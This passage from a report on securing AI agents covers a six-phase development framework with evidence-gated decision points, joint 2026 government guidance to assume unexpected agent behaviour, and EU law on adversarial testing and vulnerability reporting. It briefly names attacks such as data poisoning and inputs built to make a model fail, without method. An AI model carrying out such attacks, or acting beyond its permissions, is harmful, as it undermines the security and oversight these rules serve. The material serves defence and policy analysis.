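Syed and colleagues propose linking development and evidence more explicitly. Their framework divides an agent's life into six phases: specification, design, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring. Each phase has a list of expected evidence and a decision point at which the developer may proceed only if the evidence is good enough for the level of risk. Version C of the office assistant would have to pass stricter decision points than version A. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether agents built this way are more secure.

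Government agencies are cautious about what current tests can establish. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on adopting agents. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) summarises their advice as starting with low-risk tasks and assuming unexpected behaviour until evaluation methods mature.

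### Evidence that European law requires

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs or behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. These attacks include data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model fail. The Act sets no maximum attack success rate, so a provider has to justify its own. The requirement may not apply to the office assistant, since the high-risk categories cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring.

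A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing. That testing could give the company useful evidence about the model it rents, but it would not cover the company's own harness, tools and permissions, which determine what a successful attack can do.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this duty with the growing concern about agents that have too much permission, which the duty does not directly address. The reports will provide evidence about past attacks, but the duty does not require manufacturers to show that their agents resisted an adaptive attack before going on sale.
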